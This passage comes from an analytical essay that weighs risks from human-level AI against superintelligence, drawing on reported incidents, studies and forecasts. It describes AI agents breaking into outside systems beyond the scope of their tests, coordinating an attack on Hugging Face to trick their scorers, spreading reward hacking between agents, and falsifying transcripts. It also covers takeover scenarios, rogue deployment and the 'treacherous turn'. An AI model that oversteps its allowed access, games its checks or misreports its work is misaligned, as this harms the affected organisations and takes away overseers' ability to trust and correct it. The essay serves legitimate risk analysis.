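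A later paper, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025), found that such behaviour can develop from reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Models that learned to cheat on coding tasks during training also did worse on every test of misalignment, including blackmail scenarios. The released versions of Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 showed no misalignment on the same tests, so a model's training seems to matter a great deal. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), found some of the same effect in other training environments.

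By 2026, AI misconduct was affecting real organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other people's systems. Each time, Claude was taking a cybersecurity test whose instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the test environment to the internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

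According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of an AISI test in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. This behaviour is harder to attribute to confusion about the internet connection, because AISI had provided one on purpose. The model was running without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic builds into its general releases.

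All of these incidents grew out of tasks people had set, and none is good evidence that a model wanted to control anyone. They are still relevant, because a takeover wouldn't require malice. An AI that will break into a stranger's computer to finish a task might also resist being switched off before it had finished. But Karnofsky's argument requires a huge number of systems to hold compatible aims for months or years. Copies of one model could conceivably do so, since they share the same training and therefore the same flaws, though nobody has observed this.

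### Acting together

The evidence that AI agents can coordinate is much better. In July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test called ExploitGym. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, and it had unintentionally given some of them impossible tasks. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents contacted one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scoring software into passing them.

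The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One sent out hundreds of assignments, and others passed parts of these on. Some risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the group. At the height of the attack, more than 90% of the 533 agents then active on their shared message board quickly joined in, although their reasoning showed that they knew it was unethical.

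This weakens the objection that AI systems could never trust one another enough to cooperate. However, the agents were trying to pass a test, and their cooperation sometimes broke down into conflict. Activity also fell sharply after many agents' runs ended, including those of the main coordinators. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* adds that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat. The 1,200 were a small minority of the agents OpenAI had started, and they may have been unusually willing to join.

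*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) directly tested whether agents pick up cheating from one another. It ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. Agents in teams could also read a record of their teammates' code, and in most experiments this record showed whether the system had accepted the code.

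| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and a warning from an honest agent | 82% |
| The same warning, with a cheat not marked as accepted or rejected | 20% |

A warning seems to work much better before the system has accepted a cheat than afterwards, though the figures come from different experiments. Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

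The habit of cheating tended not to last. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation at a rate of 70%, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one. The rate fell to 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

Copying a teammate's code is also far easier than joining a conspiracy, because it requires no secrecy or long-term plan. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, every task was a programming problem, and about 80% of the agents were copies of one OpenAI model. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

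Another objection is that companies and governments would each have their own AI, and these AIs would keep one another in check. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power would not protect people if the AIs had different goals from humans and were willing to cooperate against them, because the outcome would then depend on the strength of all the AIs against that of all the humans. This follows from his assumptions, but it requires AIs built by competitors to side with one another against their owners.

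At least some AI agents oppose misconduct by other agents. tbreak describes a study of Google DeepMind agents, *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (2026). Once a method of faking proofs had spread, the agents cleared the last 34 problems in 27 minutes. But about 24% acted as whistleblowers, auditing the fake proofs, warning the others or filing complaints. They couldn't stop the cheating because they had no means of enforcement. People could give agents those means. They could also read the agents' messages or pose as agents, so a conspiracy among AIs would face some of the same risks of exposure as a human one.

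### Servers, power stations and helpers

Karnofsky thinks a large enough population of rebellious AIs would find somewhere safe to run, though he accepts that people's ability to unplug them would make a takeover harder. Human allies might rent or buy property for the AIs, or the AIs might use a company's servers while the company thought they were doing useful work. Once the AIs were strong enough, people might hesitate to attack them, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

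But a large population of AIs would be hard to hide. On Epoch AI's middle estimate for 2025, a million AI workers would need about 70,000 H100 chips. With cooling and other equipment, these would draw roughly 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 American homes. Newer chips would use less power, but still far more than a few helpers could draw at a warehouse without anyone noticing.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk that AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could run without the company's knowledge or permission (a "rogue deployment"). According to URIBurner's summary of the findings, *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it highly robust.

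People might make AI hard to shut down themselves. A government racing a foreign rival could build AI centres with their own power supply and armed guards, to protect them from spies and missiles. If the AI inside turned against people, the same defences would make it harder for anyone outside to shut it down. Heavy dependence on AI would also make it hard to shut down. For example, a hospital network that ran on AI couldn't switch it off for a week without harming patients.

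Karnofsky argues that even without a body, AI could recruit people, operate robots remotely and earn the money to pay for both. Some people would surely help, since criminal gangs already hire strangers online. But helpers can quit or go to the police once they realise what they are part of. AI that works only from a computer would also depend on people to run power stations and replace broken equipment. If it killed or drove away those people, it would soon stop running.

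It could avoid this with enough capable robots, or by forcing people to keep working. It wouldn't need to replace the whole economy at once, because existing chips could last for years. But it would need reliable electricity from the first day, which today's robots couldn't provide.

### Fighting an army

Jake Steckler, who has commanded a company in the US military, doubts that AI could defeat armed forces. *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) considers three ways it might try: seizing weapons, building its own, or getting armies not to fight. Steckler was responsible for about $400 million of equipment, including attack helicopters and drones. He thinks AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid, because military equipment is generally offline, locked up and operated by people. He also doubts that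 the US military will quickly replace this equipment with systems that AI could control. The Defense Department, for example, used 8-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019.

This is a convincing answer to the idea that AI could hack its way to military power within weeks, but less so to the idea that AI could use threats. Helicopters are of limited use against AI that runs in thousands of buildings, on servers that banks and hospitals also need. A government might also hold back if the AI threatened to release a disease.

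Steckler quotes a slower scenario from Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. In it, rogue agents first gain control of an AI company and the development of its future systems. By then, governments and armies may depend fully on those systems, which would let the agents seize military power. The future systems would probably be well beyond human level, so the scenario only partly supports Karnofsky's claim that human-level AI would be enough.

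Human-level AI would probably lose a war against humanity if it had no capable robots and no armies depended on it. But even an attempted takeover that people defeated within a month could cause mass harm, for example by releasing a contagious disease or cutting off a continent's power.

### Multiplying the odds

Steckler accepts that no single obstacle to a takeover is insurmountable, but argues that the "compounding unlikelihood" of overcoming all of them makes the worst scenarios improbable. Needing several steps does lower the odds, but the steps, like the harms in Kasirzadeh's scenario, aren't independent, so multiplying their individual probabilities can greatly understate the odds of a takeover.

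Suppose a shared hostile aim, coordination, secure resources and victory each have a 30% chance. If they were independent, the chance of all four would be 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. Now suppose there is a 25% chance that companies and armies come to depend on AI that they barely supervise. In that case each of the four has a 90% chance, and otherwise each has a 10% chance. Each still has a 30% chance overall:

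0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3

But the chance of all four is now

0.25 × 0.9⁴ + 0.75 × 0.1⁴ ≈ 0.16

or about 20 times higher. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The calculation shows that most of the danger could come from one kind of future, in which people hand over a great deal of control without good supervision.

Multiplying the probabilities of each step can also understate the risk when the steps describe only one scenario. For example, AI is less likely to seize an army's drones than to gain military power in some way. On the other hand, a failed attack could lead governments to restrict AI everywhere, which would make all the later steps less likely.

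### Warning signs

Warning signs might not give people enough time to stop an AI takeover. Karnofsky thinks there would probably be some, such as AI systems caught stealing or lying. But he points out that revolutions can turn from calm to fighting quickly, once people see a chance to win together. AI systems that expected to lose on their own would likewise have reason to behave well until they could act together.

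On 27 June, about two weeks before the Hugging Face attack, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents, but the staff on duty decided not to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Records of what agents did are also not always reliable. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. After the attack, however, OpenAI let outside researchers investigate, and AISI stopped giving models internet access as standard in its hacking tests.

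Karnofsky later helped assess this kind of danger for Anthropic. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, put the risk that the company's models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe through misaligned actions at "very low, but not fully negligible" in October 2025. By August 2026 Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to a blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's own *Risk Report* (2026) called it very unlikely that the models had severe, pervasive misalignment that the company didn't know about. If they did, Anthropic thought it only "somewhat likely" that it could prevent a catastrophe.

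METR reviewed that assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

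The judgement is reassuring about the models Anthropic had in the summer of 2026, but much less so about human-level AI, because limited capability is the one protection certain to disappear as AI approaches that level. Time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, so this protection may not last long.

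## How long would AI stay near human level?

The most detailed current forecasts imply that AI would go from roughly human level to superintelligence in a few months to two years. These forecasts are uncertain and have changed quickly, but none describes a human-level stage lasting decades.

How long AI stays near human level matters most for job displacement, which causes harm slowly. If this stage lasted 30 years, displacement could push millions of people into destitution before superintelligence existed. If it lasted six months, most employers would still be negotiating contracts when it ended. The dangers of human-level AI and superintelligence would then arrive almost together, so it would be a mistake to treat the first as urgent and the second as a far-future problem.

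### The feedback loop

I. J. Good thought a machine cleverer than any human would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion, because it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. This process could start earlier, with human-level AI. AI research consists mostly of writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results, which people do on a computer. Human-level AI could do this work too, and a company could run millions of copies to do it.

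Good's reasoning doesn't settle how fast the loop would run. A simple model shows what the speed depends on. Suppose the first doubling of AI's ability takes six months and each later doubling takes *r* times as long as the one before. For any *r* other than 1,

time for *n* doublings = 6 months × (1 − *r*^*n*) / (1 − *r*)

Ten doublings, which multiply ability by about 1,000, would take the following times.

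| *r* | Time for ten doublings | Length of the tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 19 months | About a week |
| 0.9 | 39 months | About 10 weeks |
| 1 | 60 months | 6 months |
| 1.2 | 156 months (13 years) | About 31 months |

More capable AI lowers *r* by speeding up research, but each further improvement may take more work because researchers have already found the easy ones, and that raises *r*. If a doubling of ability makes research twice as fast and the next doubling takes 1.4 times as much work, *r* is 1.4 / 2, or 0.7. If the next doubling instead takes 2.4 times as much work, *r* is 1.2 and progress slows down.

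An *r* of 0.7 can't last forever, since it would fit infinitely many doublings into 20 months. Progress must eventually slow, and the dispute is over whether this happens before or after superintelligence. Ability also has no agreed unit, so nobody knows how many doublings separate a skilled professional from a superintelligence. If there were only two, they would take about 10 months with *r* at 0.7 and about 13 months with *r* at 1.2, so the human-level stage could be short even without an explosion.

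### Faster progress at Anthropic

The best evidence that the loop has started is METR's assessment of 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They tracked progress with Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score.

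Since October 2025 this score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had thus made as much progress in one year as it previously made in nearly two. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR settled on roughly twice the earlier rate, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

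A company can speed up AI progress by buying more chips, so faster progress doesn't prove that AI is improving AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the current speed-up. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of it, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life".

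Outsiders can't check much of this because, as METR disclosed, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. The public evidence is weaker. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the released models alone could be explained by a single jump followed by a return to the old rate of progress, but says that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. METR's estimate deserves considerable weight because METR took no payment for the work and had reason to protect its reputation, but the scores cover well-specified tasks, where AI is strongest.

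Doubling the overall pace takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. AI improves through more training compute and through better software, which gets more out of the same compute. If each accounted for half of earlier progress and only software sped up, software would have to improve three times as fast:

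0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2

Software progress depends on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so a threefold gain requires nine times as much effective labour. Cotra estimates a range of 4 to 9 times to allow for uncertainty. She raises this to perhaps 10 because faster research uses up easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12.

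Cotra concludes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. In the same calculation, researchers work ten times as fast but progress only doubles, which shows how much other constraints slow research.

Anthropic has its own threshold for this kind of acceleration in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to Cotra, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. In early November, the company wrote in the filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it amended the filing to say that it had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed from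 current ones.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed an early warning threshold, but agreed that they posed little catastrophic risk. Cotra thought METR's findings already showed that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Anthropic's statement is weaker evidence than METR's estimate, because a company about to sell shares has some reason to advertise rapid progress.

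### Choosing experiments

AI already writes code well, so much now depends on research taste, the ability to choose good problems and experiments and to draw the right conclusions. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured the part that concerns experiments. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, the model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, ran the experiments. Each attempt could use one H100 chip for up to 40 hours.

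Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and took the best human attempt at each task as the standard. They then calculated

compute multiplier = compute the expert needed / compute the model needed

to reach the same score. A model that took 20 hours to match an expert's 40-hour result would have a multiplier of 2.

| Measure | Result | 95% interval |
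|---|---|---|
| Compute multiplier of the best model, Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.3 | 1.15 to 4.37 |
| Doubling time of the multiplier, 2023 to December 2025 | 14.0 months | 6.6 to 54 months |
| Doubling time of the multiplier since December 2025 | 3.0 months | 1.7 to 5.0 months |
| Doubling time of the final score, 2023 to 2026 | 14.6 months | 8.4 to 29.8 months |

The last two rows show different trends for the same models. Gains usually become harder to find as a project goes on, so a model that finishes only slightly ahead of an expert may have passed the expert's score many hours earlier. Compute savings can therefore grow quickly even while the best results improve slowly. Saving compute would speed up research that experts already know how to do. An explosion that went far beyond human ability would also need better final results, and the improvement in those shows no acceleration.

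The models also relied on known ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 of the models' chosen solutions, and none had a component new to the literature, nor did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs. The human solutions had no new components either, so this is weak evidence that people have an advantage. People were better at judging whether a result was significant. The best of them measured how much scores varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.

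Real research seldom offers a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant, and the experts did not attempt this harder version. However, a run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human attempt, so a company could spend far more on each AI attempt and still save money.

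### What could slow the loop

Experiments take time no matter how quickly researchers think. Suppose half the time on a project goes to thinking and coding and the other half to waiting for experiments. If AI makes the thinking and coding ten times as fast, the project becomes only 1.8 times as fast. Even if they took no time, the project would be only twice as fast.

Cotra's square-root formula has no such ceiling. Under it, ten times as much effective labour makes software progress about three times as fast, and a hundred times as much makes it ten times as fast. The formula assumes that good thinking can partly replace experiments. TasteVal gives this some support, since the better models got the same results from less compute. But nobody has measured how far it holds for the huge training runs at leading companies, where one experiment can occupy thousands of chips.

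More chips would relieve the shortage, but factories take years to build, and memory supply already limits how many AI processors manufacturers can make through 2027. Even if AI could design a better chip in a week, manufacturing it would still take time. Still, AI progress can accelerate with a steady supply of chips. METR found that it sped up without faster growth in training compute. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

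People can be a bottleneck too. Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into Tom Cunningham and colleagues' economic model of when software progress would sustain itself. If AI did all the research, progress would sustain itself under most of the model's plausible settings. If a third of research spending still went to people, it would do so under only about half of them, and under none if experiments also took more than about 30% of spending. So the feedback loop could stay weak until companies automate nearly all the research.

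In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues more broadly that an intelligence explosion requires growth to keep accelerating for a long time, and that defenders of this extraordinary claim have offered little evidence for it. He expects bottlenecks and physical limits to interfere with such growth. He also points out that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only steady gains in performance, for example in chess and weather forecasting.

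His case depends heavily on good ideas becoming harder to find. Economists led by Nicholas Bloom found that keeping computer chips improving at their usual pace took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Chip density doubled about 21 times over that period, or roughly every two years, so each doubling took about 14% more work than the last. In the simple model above, *r* would be below 1 if each doubling of AI's ability made research more than 14% faster, which is not a demanding condition. However, AI software may run out of easy ideas much sooner than chip design did, and it has no comparably long record.

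Thorstad's critique is strongest against the idea of an explosion that continues through many doublings. It is a weaker argument that AI would stay near human level for long, because a few more doublings might be enough to take AI beyond that level, even if each took as long as the last. METR's evidence, which did not exist when he wrote, also at least partly meets his demand for evidence.

### Forecasts of the gap

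Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe the best-known scenario of a fast transition in *AI 2027*, in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. They have since stressed that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and that their median dates were later.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared their AI 2027 predictions for 2025 with what had happened (*Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*). Measurable progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. At that pace, the one-year transition would take about 18 months, from late 2027 to mid-2029. Before counting any help from AI research, they expected a somewhat slower transition because they thought growth in training compute and staff would slow.

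Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their minds because of METR's report. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, forecasts two milestones. The first is a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers than a team of the world's best human ones. The second is AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is close to superintelligence as defined here. All the forecasters think the first will probably arrive in 2027, and they give the second a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

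| Source | Date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | April 2025 | About 12 months from automated coding to superintelligence |
| Lifland and Kokotajlo | February 2026 | About 18 months for the same transition, at the pace observed in 2025 |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | October 2026 | Median date for superintelligence moves from mid-2030 to late 2028 if TasteVal's trend holds |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027, and a 35–65% chance of AI better than top experts before 2028 |

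Jaffe and Sherburn produced the third row by putting their measurements into an existing forecasting model, and they call the result a naive extrapolation. The November forecast does not include an estimate of the gap between its two milestones, but people who think both could well arrive within about a year must expect the gap to be short.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, is more cautious. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a possibility. But he thinks a superhuman AI researcher would quickly lead to superintelligence, so his doubts are more about when the near-human stage would start than how long it would last.

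The forecasts have been wrong in both directions. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had barely moved and that they felt somewhat more confident. Twelve weeks later, they inferred from METR's report an acceleration to which even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance. Since one heavily redacted report changed their forecast this much, the forecast could easily change again.

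AI's uneven abilities make the length of the human-level stage even harder to predict. Companies train AI intensively for coding and research, so it could surpass the best AI researchers while still doing an accountant's job badly. AI that roughly matches people across all jobs might then exist only briefly, or AI might go straight from failing at many jobs to outperforming everyone.

The November forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development. If companies or governments paused before superintelligence, the human-level stage would last as long as the pause did. A pause would give people more time to make superintelligence safe, but also give employers more time to replace workers.

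### Building a system and using it

All these dates are for when a capable system would exist. Mowshowitz distinguishes the time until a system exists from the time until it affects the physical world, and the second is what matters for displacement.

New technologies can take decades to be adopted. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David described how slowly American factories switched to electric motors. Almost two decades after the first power stations opened, motors supplied less than 5% of factories' mechanical power, and they took about two more decades to reach half. Factories gained most once their owners had redesigned the buildings around the motors, but few owners did this while the old machinery still worked.

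AI should spread faster, because an insurer can start using it over the internet without rebuilding its offices. AI can also help install itself, for example by moving old records into a new system. But the insurer may still need a regulator's approval, and it has to decide who is liable when the AI wrongly refuses a claim.

If American employers replaced 4% of the country's 100 million knowledge workers with AI each year, they would replace 6 million during a human-level stage of 18 months and 40 million during one of ten years. The 4% is invented, but at any similar rate, most of the displacement would come after superintelligence arrived if the human-level stage were short.

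AI companies have adopted AI much faster than most employers. Anthropic's staff report working about twelve times as fast with AI, while national payroll data show little more than weaker hiring of young people. AI could therefore pass through the human-level stage inside a few companies before most employers have begun to reorganise around it.

Human-level AI could continue to displace workers after superintelligence exists. An insurer could still replace its claims handlers with an older, cheaper model even if another company had a superintelligence in its data centre. The resulting harm wouldn't require superhuman ability, but much of it would come too late to count as harm before superintelligence.

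Slow adoption is less of an obstacle to coercion and misuse. A government can order its own ministries to use AI for surveillance, and a hacker can use a new model the day it is released without anyone's approval. Even if AI stayed near human level for only a year, there would be time for both.

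## Is superintelligence the greater danger?

Even if human-level AI and superintelligence arrive within a year or two of each other, governments and researchers have to divide their money and attention between the two dangers. Superintelligence has the worse possible outcome because it could kill everyone, leaving nobody to correct the mistake. There is better evidence about the danger from human-level AI, but it falls well short of showing that mass harm will happen. Several well-known estimates of the chance of extinction are high enough to give superintelligence the higher expected death toll, but all such estimates are very unreliable. Some policies would reduce both dangers, which makes the choice less stark.

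### No second attempt

The case that superintelligence is the greater danger starts from two ideas that Bostrom popularized. *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the arguments for catastrophic risk by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), explains both. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any final goal can go with any level of intelligence, so a highly intelligent system need not care about people. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate steps, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown, help with a wide range of goals. For example, an AI whose only goal was to prove theorems could still use money to rent more computers. A superintelligence might therefore take things people need even if it had no hostility toward them.

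Bales and colleagues point out a gap in this reasoning. It may not matter that most conceivable goals are dangerous, because the goals AI systems actually have will depend on how developers train them. But training can instil the wrong goal without anyone noticing. In one experiment they describe, an AI learned to collect virtual apples while avoiding monsters, and it picked up shields for protection. When researchers moved it to places without monsters, it kept collecting shields.

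Human-level AI can have the wrong goals too, but people can usually see what went wrong and try again. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, outside researchers investigated and the UK AI Security Institute changed its own tests. A superintelligence might stop people from finding or fixing the problem. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI hides its plans until it is too strong for anyone to resist. Developers could learn very little from its good behaviour before then.

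Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) take the argument furthest. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky compares the problem to launching a space probe. In 1982 NASA sent new software to its Viking 1 lander on Mars to protect the battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so engineers could no longer use the remote link they had built in for repairing mistakes.

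Developers can safely experiment only on AI that is too weak to kill everyone. They must then hope that what they learned still holds for AI that is strong enough to do so. Yudkowsky says you can't find out whether someone would be honest with a billion dollars by lending them ten, since even a thief might return the ten. The borrower doesn't get cleverer, so the same problem could arise with a very large population of human-level AIs that would lose a conflict today but might win one later. Superintelligence makes the problem worse, because people also couldn't anticipate what the AI might do.

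The usual reply is that people will learn a great deal from weaker systems first. Several researchers quoted in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay accept that there will be a first critical attempt, but think earlier experiments could make it much safer. A commenter on MIRI's *The Problem* adds that if roughly human-level AIs exist for several years before far superhuman ones, superintelligence will arrive in a crucially different world. Those human-level AIs could do safety research, for example. But if the human-level stage lasts only months, there will be little time for this. A contributor to *A non review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that even gradual progress wouldn't solve the problem, because lessons from failures that people survive must still apply to the first failure they wouldn't survive.

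Yudkowsky makes a good case that a failure could be final, but his case that failure is nearly certain is weaker. Viking 1 landed safely and worked for six years before a faulty update ended its mission, so engineers sometimes get difficult things right without a rehearsal. He would answer, correctly, that NASA understood its probes far better than anyone understands AI models. A Lawfare review calls the book's thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether misaligned AI would actually defeat humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists.

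Karnofsky puts takeover well ahead of unemployment because civilisation has come through great upheavals before, and he wants to concentrate on harm that could be permanent. In Cold Takes he adds that if unemployment, unrest and propaganda were the biggest dangers from AI, he would probably still be working to help people in low-income countries today. His reason is that people who prepare for speculative problems often find that the problems never come or take another form.

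This ranking is based on how permanent the harm is, not on how intelligent the AI is. Karnofsky also applies it to takeover by human-level AI, so it doesn't show that superintelligence in particular deserves priority. The ranking also treats two groups of people as separate when they may overlap. If AI displaces workers in poor countries whose governments can't afford to support them, many of the people AI makes destitute will be those he would otherwise be helping.

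### Slow adoption and missing evidence

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this picture almost entirely. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They expect AI to change the economy over decades, because they see inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to use them as separate stages, each with its own limit on how fast it can go. For example, a hospital tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use. It had relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

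Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence that adoption is slow still looks fairly good. They cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, though it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. AI companies have since adopted their own products very quickly, but national employment data still show only a narrow effect. If adoption takes decades, though, mass displacement of workers will also be slow. Their argument is therefore a reason to worry less about both superintelligence and human-level AI, not to rank human-level AI as the greater danger.

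Two parts of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument are less reassuring about superintelligence. They think AI's risks come mainly from deploying it, so the speed of research matters little. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test inside OpenAI, and no customer had deployed them. They also say they are describing the median outcome and have not tried to estimate probabilities. Someone can believe AI will most likely be a normal technology and still think there is a 5% chance of disaster.

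El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, sorts AI risks by the evidence for them. He calls labour displacement and concentrated power "observable", and misaligned superintelligence and self-improving AI "speculative". He found no case of sustained, autonomous self-improvement in the sixty years since Good described an intelligence explosion, and he concludes that people should become more sceptical that a catastrophe will happen soon.

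Good's argument predicts an explosion only once AI can do AI research, so most of those sixty years are weak evidence against it. The record El Louadi examined also ends nearly a year before METR's assessment of Anthropic, which tentatively attributed most of a recent speed-up to AI. It is no longer right to say that nobody has observed any feedback, although people still set the direction, so this is not the autonomous process he was looking for.

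As evidence that progress is slowing, he reports that annual gains on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But the best score had already reached 92.3% in 2024, which left fewer than eight points to gain. He also applies a looser standard to the risks he calls observable. For job displacement, he cites more than 300 million jobs "at risk", which is a forecast rather than a count of people who have lost work.

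The computer scientist Cal Newport agrees that superintelligence is far off but thinks the attempt to build it is already dangerous. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport blames the Hugging Face attack on reckless testing by a company that believed it was in a race of historic importance. He gives little support for his claim that today's companies are "many, many key technical innovations away" from superintelligence, and it is hard to reconcile with METR's evidence. His argument about the danger of the race is stronger, because a company that thinks humanity's future depends on its winning has a reason to accept smaller harms along the way, whether or not it ever builds a superintelligence.

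### Would it destroy what it could tax?

Even a misaligned superintelligence might have reasons to keep people alive. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) assumes that it cares nothing for human welfare and wants as many resources as it can get, then asks what it would gain by stealing. In his first case, people can still punish theft, for example by cutting off the AI's electricity. The AI then trades if trading would leave it with more than stealing and being punished. If there are several superintelligences, people can flee from one that takes too much, so each has a reason to limit what it takes.

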